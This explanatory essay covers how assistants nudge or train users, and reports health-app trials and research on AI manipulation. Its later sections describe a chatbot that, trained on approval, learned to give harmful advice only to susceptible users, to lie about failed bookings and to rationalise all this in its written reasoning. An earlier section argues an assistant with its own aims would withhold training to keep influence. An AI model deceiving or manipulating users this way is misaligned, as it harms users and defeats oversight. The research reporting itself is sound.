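Training requires the assistant to know the least about the user's own life. The tutor doesn't need to know which hotel is cheap, only that prices vary most at the end of the route. An assistant that highlights facts must already know them, and one that awards points must have solved the user's whole planning problem. An assistant that knows this much could simply tell the user what to do. The reason to highlight facts or award points instead is that the user keeps the final decision, and may have reasons the assistant doesn't know about.

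Points could also make the original impairment worse. People adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the task, so someone who gets a reliable score for every step has little reason to look further. In a preliminary follow-up to the point experiments, people did not seem to do worse once the points were removed, but they were tested only on the same task. Nobody has yet tested whether using such an app for months would affect planning in other tasks.

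The systematic review *The impact of artificial intelligence on students' metacognition* finds that AI tools can help students plan, monitor and adjust their own learning. The benefits were clearest when teachers trained students to use the tools or when the prompts were designed for the task, and less clear when use was open-ended. The spider experiments also suggest that how much people learn depends on the kind of help they get, since people learned little from corrections to their moves and a good deal from corrections to their planning.

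### Why an assistant might prefer to keep nudging

An assistant that shares all of the user's aims should teach whenever a lasting skill is worth the effort of learning it. An assistant with some aims of its own has a reason to nudge instead, because after a nudge it can still nudge or teach later, while successful teaching removes the bias that the nudge relied on.

Suppose the assistant and the user want the same thing in eight of the next ten decisions and different things in the other two. When they agree, each receives 0.9 if the user is nudged and 1 if the user is trained, because nudges are less efficient. When they disagree, a nudged user does what the assistant wants, and a trained user does what the user wants. Whoever gets their way receives 1, and the other receives 0.

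| Total over ten decisions | Keep nudging | Train the user |
|---|---|---|
| For the assistant | 7.2 + 2 = 9.2 | 8 |
| For the user | 7.2 | 8 + 2 = 10 |

The assistant keeps nudging even though training would work better in most of the decisions. With these numbers, it prefers nudging to training as soon as it and the user disagree in more than one decision in eleven. An observer might see nothing wrong for a long time, because most of the nudges help the user and the only sign of the conflict is the missing training.

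The argument assumes that training removes the bias completely and permanently. The tutor's effect was weaker in a new task, and nobody has tested it after more than a day. A trained user might still accept a bad default. If training is this limited, it helps the user less, and an assistant with its own aims loses less influence by providing it.

### Nudging oneself

Users can also nudge themselves. Reijula and Hertwig (2020) call this self-nudging and see the behavioural research behind nudges as a source of tools for self-control. For example, someone who wants to eat better can put fruit at eye level in their kitchen. They can undo this at any time, unlike someone who has asked a casino to ban them.

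A person needs to think ahead only once to set up a self-nudge, without any lasting change in how they plan. A self-nudge also avoids the conflict in the ten decisions above, because the person it affects chooses its aim. But it takes some effort and understanding. Other voluntary methods of self-control, from saving loose change to joining Weight Watchers, have had mixed results, and many people give them up.

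Callaway and colleagues point out that the goal of a nudge is explicit in their method, which would let users control how a program nudges them. A user might ask it to make long-term costs easier to see when comparing phone contracts, but not to favour any provider. The program would then work out which facts to highlight, which people find hard, and the user could change the goal or switch the nudges off. The user controls the nudges only if they can see what the program is maximising and check that it is the goal they set.

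## Exercise and dental-care apps: what happened with real users

People played the planning games in short, paid sessions. An exercise or toothbrushing app has to influence people for weeks while they are busy with other things. Trials of such apps can test the therapy-app models' assumptions that a message works as well on the fortieth day as on the first and that it can change a particular decision weight or belief.

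### Randomising every prompt

In a micro-randomised trial, everyone has the app, whereas an ordinary randomised trial gives some people the app and others nothing. Several times a day, the app sends or withholds a prompt at random, and researchers compare what the same people do after a prompt with what they do when none is sent. Gazi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, explain that this design measures the short-term effect of a prompt, how that effect depends on the situation, and how it changes over time.

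Five decisions a day for six weeks give 210 randomised moments per person, so a few dozen people can be enough. But the design measures the effect of single prompts better than the effect of the whole app. If the prompts gradually built a habit, people would also walk more at moments without a prompt, and the comparison would miss that gain.

### HeartSteps: a walking prompt that soon lost its effect

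HeartSteps is a phone app that suggests short bouts of activity to people who sit a lot. Its micro-randomised trials began in 2015. In the first, the app could send a suggestion five times a day for 42 days. *Modeling Time-Varying Effects of Mobile Health Interventions Using Longitudinal Functional Data* (2024), which analyses 37 of the participants, gives the probabilities each time as 0.3 for a walk of two to five minutes, 0.3 for a minute or two of movement, and 0.4 for no suggestion.

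*Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (Klasnja, Smith and colleagues, 2019) reported results for 44 adults. A suggestion added 35 steps to an average of 253 in the following half hour, a 14% gain that fell just short of statistical significance. Three suggestions a day would add about 105 steps, or roughly a minute of walking. Suggestions to walk increased steps by 24%, while suggestions to get up and move had no detectable effect.

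The effect behind these averages fell steeply during the study. At the start, a suggestion of either kind added 167 steps, or 66%, and a walking suggestion more than doubled the step count. A straight-line decline from 66% that averaged 14% over six weeks would have reached zero after about four weeks. *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) reanalyzed the data by estimating each week separately, without assuming a straight line, and found the same downward pattern.

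Early prompts might still have started a habit. *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025) looked for this by comparing the suggestions people got in the first five weeks with their daily steps in the sixth. It found no detectable effect on average. For a suggestion at the beginning, the estimate was 344 extra steps a day in week six, but that is twice what such a suggestion added in the half hour after it arrived. This estimate is a reason to study the first days more closely, but it is weak evidence that a single notification can change someone's routine.

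### What habituation does to the three-window policy

People respond less to a message the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* that too many prompts can also burden users and drive them away from an app.

The three-window policy assumes that every message works as well as the first. In the therapy model, for example, the short-sighted user has a γ of 0.1, and their sessions succeed 60% of the time. This user needs a γ of 0.86 to exercise when they are four steps from the goal, 0.68 at three steps and 0.30 at two. If a daily reminder raised γ by 0.8 every day, γ would be 0.9 at each decision, and the user would keep exercising until the last step, where they no longer need help.

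Now suppose each reminder has only 80% of the effect of the one before. Over the first four days γ is 0.90, 0.74, 0.61 and 0.51. A single failed session at four or three steps from the end now ends the programme, because the next day's reminder is too weak for that distance. The user has a 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% chance of getting through both steps. At two steps from the end, the reminders remain strong enough for several attempts, so almost everyone who gets that far reaches the last step. An assistant that expected reminders to keep their full effect would start helping this user, but in nearly two cases out of three the user would not finish.

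A break from messages may restore their effect. Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment*, point to a 2020 model by Mintz and others that includes both habituation and recovery. Under such a model, the assistant should sometimes stay silent even at distances where the user needs help. The three-window policy instead sends a message every day at those distances.

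Habituation probably explains only part of the decline in HeartSteps. Someone who has already added an evening walk has less room for another, so a prompt can lose its measured effect partly because earlier ones worked. The trial can't separate the two explanations, so we don't know whether users have stopped noticing the prompts, in which case the app should change them, or have formed a habit, in which case it can stop sending them.

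### Learning when to send a walking prompt

Later versions of HeartSteps used reinforcement learning to choose the moments. Xu and colleagues give the details of three trials:

| Version | Participants | Length per person | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 59 cardiac patients in Seattle | 6 months | January 2019 to February 2020 |
| v3 | 60 cardiac patients in Seattle | 9 months | October 2019 to March 2021 |
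| v4 | 79 overweight adults in Southern California | 12 months | June 2020 to October 2022 |

The algorithm, a contextual bandit with Thompson sampling, estimates how much a suggestion helps in a given situation and how uncertain that estimate is. The more likely a suggestion is to lead to more steps now, the more often the algorithm sends one. At an estimated probability of 70%, it sends one roughly 70% of the time, which lets it keep testing its estimates. It also counts recent suggestions, so it can learn that another one may help less. But it doesn't model why the person is sitting still, and it contains nothing like a discount factor.

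An algorithm that partly acts at random can look as if it has learned something when it hasn't. In *Did we personalize?*, Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) checked for this in a HeartSteps trial with 91 users, 63 of whom had provided enough data. For 17 of them, the algorithm almost always predicted that a suggestion would help, and for one it almost always predicted the opposite. The researchers then reran the algorithm 500 times on simulated versions of these people for whom suggestions made no difference. No rerun produced as many as 17 people for whom suggestions seemed to help nearly all the time. When the researchers examined each of the 18 people separately, they concluded that chance could plausibly explain the result for five of them but was unlikely to explain it for the other 13.

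The algorithm also seems to have learned that suggestions help many people more at times of day when their step counts have recently been steady. Its designers expected app use to matter too, but the apparent differences linked to app use were fewer than chance alone produced in the reruns.

So the algorithm did learn something about individuals, but the trials were not designed to test whether that made them walk more. In the year-long trial, for example, everyone got the app after a week of only wearing a tracker, according to its protocol, *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*.

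The HeartSteps team has since changed its aim. The earlier algorithm tried to maximise steps in the next half hour, but Gazi, Gao and their co-authors cite evidence that people's feelings about exercise better predict whether they keep it up. The next version therefore tracks those feelings and pairs suggestions with something pleasant. *Improving Affective Associations With Physical Activity via a Message-Based mHealth Intervention (WalkToJoy)* describes a six-week feasibility study in which some participants got walking suggestions with animated pictures of cute animals. In the therapy model's terms, the team now targets how burdensome walking feels instead of today's action.

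### Oralytics: prompts that arrive after the brushing

Oralytics combines a sensor-equipped electric toothbrush with an app that can send a prompt before the morning and evening brushing. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the first Oralytics trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each patient took part for 70 days, so the algorithm decided 140 times per person whether to send a prompt.

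That is very little data about one person, and the data is noisy. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) explains that the designers did not expect it to be enough for an algorithm that models the user as a full MDP. They chose a bandit like the one in HeartSteps and subtracted a penalty from its reward to represent the later harm of sending too many prompts. They also had it learn one set of rules for all participants. In simulations based on the trial, learning about each person separately brought no advantage with this little data. It led to an average of 69.4 seconds of good brushing, against 69.7 with the shared rules.

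The algorithm did learn to tell some situations apart. It estimated that prompts helped in the evening when people had recently brushed for only about 28 seconds, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It estimated that they did not help in the morning when people were already brushing for about 100 seconds, had received many prompts and had opened the app. The second situation resembles the window near the goal in which an assistant should stay silent. Prompts also seemed to help in a third situation, but reruns like those for HeartSteps showed that chance could explain that result. Trella and colleagues left the trial's main question, whether the prompts improved brushing, to a separate analysis.

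Many of the prompts came too late to work. The app timed them by the brushing times that participants had given at the start and never updated. *Learning When to Intervene on Habitual Behaviors* (Gullapalli, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) examined the 1,808 mornings and evenings with both a prompt and a brushing. In 47.6% of them, the person had brushed before the prompt arrived. When the prompt came first, the person brushed 2.2 hours later on average.

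An assistant that infers impairments from behaviour could easily misread such data. If someone brushes at seven and ignores a reminder the app sends at eight, a BMRL assistant could wrongly infer that reminders can't influence them.

In a second Oralytics trial, which lasts up to 135 days per person, the app learns when each participant is likely to brush but decides by coin toss whether to send a prompt. Among the 20 people who had completed the trial by 20 April 2026, 58.8% of scheduled times were followed by brushing within three hours. The figure would have been 48.8% if the app had relied on the times they gave at the start. The method works less well for people with irregular routines, and the trial has not yet shown that better timing improves brushing.

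### PEARL: matching messages to barriers

The largest and most recently published of these trials is PEARL, which Google ran for 60 days in 2024 with 13,463 users of its Fitbit activity trackers. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*. One group got no extra messages. People in the other three groups got one message a day from the same collection, which covered six themes: ability, planning, physical opportunity, social opportunity, the benefits of activity and making time for it.

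The groups differed in how the app picked the message. In the first group, it picked at random. In the second, it favoured themes the person had reported as barriers in an initial survey. In the third, it used a contextual bandit that learned from everyone's steps in the 24 hours after each message.

| Average steps per day | Month before | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 5,660 | 6,050 | 5,949 |
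| Random messages | 5,594 | 6,061 | 5,948 |
| Messages matched to the survey | 5,615 | 6,055 | 5,969 |
| Messages chosen by learning | 5,606 | 6,282 | 6,096 |

All the groups walked more, including the one that got no messages. In the first month the learning group gained 296 steps a day more than the group without messages, and clearly more than the other two groups. In the second month its lead over the group without messages was 210 steps a day. That difference was statistically significant on its own, but it was not one of the four comparisons Lee and colleagues had chosen in advance for that month, none of which was significant. The analysis covers only the 7,711 people who met its requirements, including wearing the tracker often enough every month, so the results describe people who kept using it.

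The learning algorithm's lead over random messages may have been modest partly because the algorithm often chose at random too. By Lee and colleagues' definition of their settings, it did so 70% or 80% of the time, although another sentence in the same passage implies the reverse. Either way, it sent only 10% more messages about ability and 7% more evening messages than the random group received.

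The survey-matched group comes closest to testing the therapy-app models' central idea, that different impairments need different messages. Matching made practically no difference. In the second month, this group gained 12 more steps a day than the random group, with a margin of error of about 160 either way.

However, the messages were only weakly matched to each person's problems. The chance that a message would be on a given theme was proportional to 5 minus the person's survey score for that theme. Someone who scored 2 on planning and 4 on everything else would get planning messages 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% under random choice, so most of their messages would still be about something other than their main problem. The survey answers also stayed fixed for 60 days, and some messages relied on facilities the user didn't have, such as stairs or pavements.

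None of the trials described here has tested whether a message works better when it fits the person's estimated impairment. A trial could test this by estimating a decision parameter for each person, such as γ or the believed chance of success, and then randomising whether the message fits. For example, both short-sighted and underconfident users would get either a reminder of what they want to do when they are fitter or a chart of their progress. If the therapy model is right, the reminder should work better for short-sighted users and the chart for underconfident ones. If the same message worked best for both groups, there would be no point in estimating the parameter, however accurately.

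User satisfaction can't replace such a test. In PEARL's exit survey, 37% of the learning group rated the messages' customisation and relevance favourably, compared with 27% of the random group. But so did 11% of the group that received no messages, and almost half of that group said they would recommend the messages to friends.

### How large an effect should one expect?

PEARL's results are disappointing only if one expected a larger effect. A 2022 meta-analysis by Mertens and colleagues put the average effect of nudges at d = 0.43, though the research blog Data Colada disputes that figure. The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. In PEARL's second month the standard deviation was about 2,070 steps a day, so an effect of 0.43 would have been about 890 steps a day.

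Journals' preference for positive results inflates such averages. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data with a method that averages over several models of this preference. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) gives their corrected estimate as d = 0.04 and that of Szászi and colleagues as −0.01. In PEARL, a d of 0.04 would be about 80 steps. People who received random or survey-matched messages took 63 and 75 more steps, respectively, than people who received none, differences too small to distinguish from zero. The learning group's 210-step difference corresponds to a d of 0.10.

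Data Colada objects that an average over such different interventions is meaningless, corrected or not. In their *Rejoinder* on Bayesian Spectacles, Maier and colleagues agree that the differences between studies are important. An average near zero could still mean that some nudges work very well and many hardly at all. In a letter to the journal *PNAS*, Szászi and colleagues conclude that there is no reason to expect large and consistent effects, apart from a few exceptions such as defaults. They cite DellaVigna and Linos, who studied trials by two government "nudge units" and found smaller effects than in published academic studies.

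Lee and colleagues calculated that they needed 1,392 people per group to detect a gain of 200 steps a day. The required number grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting a gain of 80 steps would take about 8,700 per group. Testing matching takes even more people, because researchers must detect a difference between two messages that may each have little effect.

### Can imagining the future make people more patient?

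None of these apps measured whether its messages changed a decision parameter. The best evidence that such a parameter can be changed comes from experiments with episodic future thinking, which means vividly imagining future events.

Typically, participants list events they expect, such as a wedding or a holiday. They then choose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later, with a reminder of an event planned for the day of the later payment. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting* covers 24 such experiments up to 2019, and in 20 of them people discounted the future less. Because a coming wedding doesn't make the money more valuable, the result suggests that people gave the future more weight, which is what a γ message needs to achieve.

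Vivid thinking seems to reduce discounting mainly when it is about the future. In *Mix and Match*, O'Donnell, Hollis-Hansen and Epstein (2018) had 160 people think vividly about either future or recent events. Those who imagined the future discounted delayed payments less, whether or not the dates of the events matched those of the payments. This is convenient for a therapy app, because the imagined event would not have to fall on the day when the shoulder is likely to be healed. In *A fragile effect*, Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024) tested memories in three experiments and found an effect only under some conditions and on some measures.

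Only five of the 24 experiments measured behaviour, and they found reductions in smoking and calorie intake, among other things. *Putting prospection into practice* also reports that people eat less high-calorie food in the laboratory after imagining their future. In the trial by Fontes and colleagues, daily practice reduced both discounting and drinking. Studies of patients with chronic diseases gave mixed results.

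Even where people both discounted less and smoked or ate less, the first change may not have caused the second. Imagining a holiday can also improve someone's mood or remind them of how they want to look on the beach, and either might keep them from a second helping. An app could use the exercise without knowing why it works. But an assistant that chooses between messages by calculating their effect on γ needs to know, because an exercise that works through mood would suit different people than one that works by reducing discounting.

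### Coaches built on language models

A language model could address some of PEARL's problems by asking users what got in their way today, instead of relying on a survey from two months ago. PEARL used language models only to help write its messages. Experts wrote about 20 messages for each theme and approved another five to ten that a model had generated.

*MoveMentor* (Vandelanotte, Trost and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomised trial of a more ambitious system, a digital assistant that combines a language model with reinforcement learning to get adults to be more active. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models in Behavioral Psychology for Scalable Physical Activity Coaching* applies a different kind of matching, based on a theory that groups people by their readiness to change, starting with those not yet considering it. Readiness is different from impairment as the therapy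 model uses the term, because a person may be fully ready to exercise and still misjudge the odds of success.

A coach that people can talk to may hold their attention longer than a notification does, but that alone wouldn't show that it had taught them anything. HeartSteps and PEARL measured steps while the messages were still arriving. The study of the drinking-water chatbot followed people for two weeks after the help ended, and by then the chatbot's points no longer made a detectable difference. A trial would have to switch the coach off and keep counting steps to find out whether it works as a boost.

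## The same model with another aim: steering people toward a target they did not choose

The walking, brushing and therapy apps served goals that their users had accepted, but the same calculations work for any goal. The therapy app earned a reward of +1 for each day the user exercised. A shop's app that earns +1 for each purchase can estimate the same decision parameters and pick the message most likely to lead to a sale.

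Suppose a user can either watch another episode tonight, which is worth 3 now, or go to bed, which is worth −1 now and 10 tomorrow. If the user discounts tomorrow's value by a factor γ, going to bed is worth −1 + 10γ, so the user goes to bed only if γ is above 0.4.

| User's γ | Assistant that serves the user's wish to sleep | Assistant that maximises viewing time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Tries to raise γ above 0.4 | Does nothing |
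| 0.5 | Does nothing | Tries to lower γ below 0.4 |

Both assistants need the same model of the user and the same threshold. The one that maximises viewing time exploits the impairment of the user with γ = 0.3. It also tries to impair the other user, for example by starting the next episode before they have thought about tomorrow. An assistant can also exploit or create misjudged odds. A betting app that shows only other people's wins makes users think they are more likely to win, much as a progress chart makes an underconfident patient think they are more likely to succeed.

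### Steering people in three games

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, tested such steering on people. They trained a neural network on records of people playing simple games to predict a player's next choice. They then trained a second program against this simulated player until it could bring about a target behaviour. Finally, new participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk played against the second program.

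| Game | What the program controlled | Its target | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares to win small prizes | When each square would pay | More choices of one particular square | 157 | 70% of choices, where 50% would mean no preference |
| Press a key for a common symbol, hold back for a rare one | The order of the symbols | More mistakes | 139 | 11.7 mistakes, against 9.5 with a random order |
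| Invest money with a partner over ten rounds | How much the partner paid back | The highest earnings for itself | 209 | Earned more than a partner that repaid at random |

The program had to give both squares exactly 25 prizes, so it could not make one more rewarding than the other. Instead, it tended to place the non-target square's prizes at moments when the player was unlikely to choose that square. In the key-pressing game, it had no access to the player's responses and could change only the order of the symbols.

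Successful steering depended on an accurate model of the player. The program that had practised on simulated people got a standard learning algorithm to choose the target square only 55% of the time. A program that had practised on that algorithm got it to choose the target 73% of the time, but succeeded only 58% of the time with simulated people.

The participants had no reason to care which square they chose, and each prize was worth one cent. The 70% result is therefore evidence that a program can create a preference where there was none, but not that it can make people abandon a goal they already hold. The investment game comes closer to a real conflict of interest, because the participant did not get back any money the program kept. The program built trust with generous repayments in the early rounds and then sharply reduced them.

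Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a program to equalize both sides' earnings in the investment game. With 155 other participants, it left a smaller earnings gap than either the selfish program or random repayments did. It used the same method and model of the player as the selfish program, and only the reward was different.

### Why more use can mean less benefit

A platform can steer its users badly even if everyone who runs it wants them to be happy. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips. The guests may have loved the chips, or they may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

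In their model, a user looks at one item after another, such as posts or videos. An impulsive side reacts to each item at once, and a reflective side decides only when the impulsive one is not interested. Four numbers describe the situation:

- v is the average value of an item while the reflective side still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side wants another.
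- p is the chance that an item triggers the impulse to continue. The model calls this moreishness.

The expected number of items per visit, T, and the expected benefit to the user, S, are

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the items that the user wants to see. The second covers those that come afterwards, when the user has had enough but impulse keeps them there. If S is negative, the user stays away. With q = 0.9, v = 2 and W = 1, the user wants ten items on average, and the results are as follows:

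| Moreishness p | Items per visit | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 20 | 0 |
| Anything higher | 0 | 0 |

If a platform made its content steadily harder to stop consuming, use would double, peaking just as a visit became worthless to the user, and then suddenly stop. The benefit never falls below zero here because the user's reflective side knows how long the visits will last and can decide not to come. A naive user who underestimates p would keep visiting even when the visits left them worse off.

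Moreishness is not always bad, because people may also enjoy the content that hooks them. If v rises evenly from 2 to 3 as p rises from 0 to 1, the user benefits most when p is about 0.68, where they consume 12 items per visit. Use is highest when p is about 0.95, where they consume more than 29 items per visit but again get no benefit.

People can also use a platform more and benefit less without acting on impulse. For example, a platform might replace short instructional videos with long series that take a while to get to the point. If this raises q to 0.95 and lowers v to 1.4, the user watches 20 items instead of 10 but gets a benefit of 8 instead of 10.

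### What clicks can and cannot reveal

The length of a visit doesn't show which side of the user was in control. Suppose one feed has q = 0.9, p = 0.5 and v = 2, and another has q = 0.5, p = 0.9 and v = 6. Visits to both average 11 items, with the same spread of lengths, because p and q affect visit length in the same way. But a visit is worth 9 to the user on the first feed and only 1 on the second.

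To tell such feeds apart, the platform needs another kind of information. It could ask users how long they had meant to stay. If they meant to see 10 items and saw 14, the four extra items imply a p of 0.8. It could also ask how satisfied they were. If satisfaction rises with the length of a visit and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too moreish.

Surveys produce far less data than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to identify the content for which more use is a good sign. Reducing regretted time should not be the only aim, because users who never visit also have no regretted time.

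### A chatbot that learned whom to mislead

Language models can learn from users' approval much as a feed learns from clicks. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get a thumbs-up from simulated users. The model had already had safety training and at first behaved well in almost all of their tests.

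After a few rounds of training, the AI encouraged users who wanted support for a harmful habit. It told users their booking had gone through when the booking tool had failed. It left out the risks when users were considering something dangerous, and it agreed with extreme political opinions.

The most troubling result came from a version of the harmful-habit test in which only 2% of the simulated users rewarded bad advice. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and gave them bad advice, while it treated everyone else properly. Suppose 98 of 100 users approve only of responsible answers and two approve only of harmful ones. Answering everyone responsibly gets 98 approvals, but giving each group the answers it likes gets all 100, so training a model to win approval can produce this targeting without anyone intending it.

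It is also easy to miss. If 2% of users get harmful answers, a reviewer who reads conversations with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of seeing none of the affected users. The trained models also often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

Williams and colleagues simulated all of these users and set them up to reward harmful answers. The experiment therefore shows what training on approval can produce if such users exist, but not how many there are or how a much more capable model would behave.

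### Which version of the user should the assistant serve?

A better measure of what users want is not enough if the assistant can change what they want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. The assistant can't obey both requests. If its reward depends on her later satisfaction, it may earn more reward by soothing her worries about her health than by helping her eat well.

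To analyse such cases, they extend the Markov decision process so that the person's way of judging outcomes can change from step to step, partly because of what the system does. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He values seeing the first one at −100, but it turns him into a believer who values each further one at +100. Showing him one at each of three steps gives a total of +100, while showing him none gives 0. A system that maximises the sum of his satisfaction, as he feels it at each step, will therefore convert him.

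They compare eight possible objectives and find a weakness in each:

| What the system maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction at each moment, as the user feels it then | It pays to make the user easier to satisfy |
| Satisfaction as the user judges it at the end | Earlier objections no longer count |
| Satisfaction by the user's initial preferences | The user can't change their mind |
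| Satisfaction by the preferences the user would have had without the system | The system can't help those preferences improve |
| Satisfaction at each moment, with no effect on preferences allowed | Doing nothing may be the only option |
| Satisfaction at the next step only | The system is less capable and may still mislead |
| Satisfaction by one "correct" set of preferences | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
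| Only what every version of the user prefers to having no system | Doing nothing may be the only option |

Serving a user's initial preferences can also harm the user. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life. A system that judges everything by his present ambition will push him into that life and keep him there.

An assistant that corrects impairments relies on one "correct" set of preferences. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Evans and colleagues' program, which inferred preferences while allowing for biases. For the therapy app, choosing that set seems easy as long as the patient clearly wants to recover.

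The strictest objective, under which every version of the user must agree, would nevertheless rule out much of what the app does. In the earlier example, a user two sessions from recovery finds the exercises worth finishing if γ = 0.9 but not if γ = 0.1. The impatient version would rather not have the app, so the app would have to stay silent.

### What recent measurements show

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried to change participants' views on public policy, an investment or a food supplement without revealing its goal. In one condition it had instructions to use manipulative tactics, and in another it had only the hidden goal and a ban on deception. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead.

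In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. The most common tactics were appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and disparagement of other groups. The model changed more opinions than the cards did in both conditions, but it did not change significantly more when it manipulated more often. This may be because the measure of success also counts people who changed their minds for good reasons.

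Results differed between topics. For the supplements, the model without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening a view people already leaned towards. Results from India also differed from those in the other two countries on most measures. A low score in one setting is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless in another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) similarly found no stable tendency to manipulate in the several leading models it tested. Their behaviour depended mainly on whether manipulation earned a reward and whether the user put up with it in some tasks, and mainly on how difficult the manipulation was in others.

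These experiments gave the models a reason to steer people. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead searched 1.5 million ordinary conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for exchanges that could distort a user's view of reality, replace the user's own value judgments or lead the user to act against their values. In the most common severe form, the assistant might confirm a user's elaborate belief that others were persecuting them. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential of this kind. On a service with a million conversations a day, that could still mean hundreds daily.

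Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them than to other conversations. Some later regretted sending messages the assistant had written for them, and made comments such as "it wasn't me". A model trained to predict which answers people prefer, and to favour honest and harmless ones, also sometimes chose the more disempowering answer.

This supports the premise of the 2024 experiment, that some people reward answers that may harm them. It doesn't show that Claude had learned to look for such people. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a user did afterward. In conversations that users rated, the problem seemed to grow between late 2024 and late 2025, but the cause is unclear, since the people giving feedback may have changed.

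### Penalising changes the user would not have made alone

One safeguard compares what users come to want with what they would have wanted without the system. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, using simulated users of a recommender system, which chooses what people see in a feed. To approximate life without the system, they showed users random items, and they called the preferences that users then developed "natural". They rewarded the recommender for showing items that users would also have liked with their initial preferences and with their natural ones.

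| Value of the recommended items, judged by | Ordinary objective | Objective with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| The user's initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| The user's natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum, before rounding | 6.33 | 16.05 |

With the ordinary objective, the recommender drew users towards tastes that were easy to serve, and their earlier selves would have got nothing out of the result. The safeguard prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%. The separate rows are more informative than the higher sum, because the new objective maximises that sum.

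A real platform can't observe its users' preferences directly, so it would have to estimate them with a model. When the researchers did this, the model still ranked the two recommenders correctly. Its estimate of the sum was nearly right for the safer recommender, but for the ordinary one it was 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. This error made the recommender that most needed attention look better than it was.

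The larger difficulty is that the comparison relies on a random feed, which can also shape a user's tastes, and nobody knows what those tastes would have been without any feed. The penalty also applies to welcome changes. If a therapy app helps an impatient person become more patient, the penalty would count that success as a deviation, because the person would have stayed impatient without the app.

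### Limiting what the system may do

Another approach is to forbid the system from using certain things as a means to its goal. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) illustrates this with a robot whose shortest route is a riverside path where a person is standing in the way. An ordinary planner pushes the person into the river to take the short route. With the modified objective, the robot still takes the short route when it is free, but it gains nothing by moving the person, so it goes around.

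The same idea could stop a recommender from changing users' preferences as a means to its goal. It would not stop all influence, because the recommender could still change preferences as a side effect. It is also a poor fit for an assistant that corrects impairments, because such an assistant is supposed to work by changing how the user decides.

Designers can also make the system plan less far ahead. It then can't carry out slow schemes, and it has less incentive to influence people in ways that are rewarded only later. But some harmful influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks right away but eventually loses the user's trust, and only a system that plans further ahead will take that loss into account. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no planning distance is safe in general.

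A simpler measure is to limit the assistant to a list of permitted messages, like the one experts approved for the PEARL walking trial. This rules out threats and lies, but the assistant could still steer people by choosing which message to send and when, since timing alone was enough to steer people in the game with two squares.

Blocking one tactic can also lead a system to find another. Williams and colleagues had a second language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking test, this stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking at all, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. Adding ordinary safety training data, even up to three quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harmful advice about habits, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests.

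### Auditing the objective

An auditor can start by asking what the system maximises and whether that tracks what users want. For a feed, the surveys described above would help answer this. For a chatbot trained on approval, the auditor should look separately at people who are unusually dependent or easy to persuade, because averages over all users are not enough.

A chatbot's stated reasons are a poor guide to whether it is steering the user. When Williams and colleagues let their trained model write out its reasoning before answering, that reasoning nearly always presented harmful advice as good for the user. Another language model could detect the blatant cases but often missed the subtle ones. The most revealing check is to test the chatbot on conversations like those used in training, which usually only the developer has.

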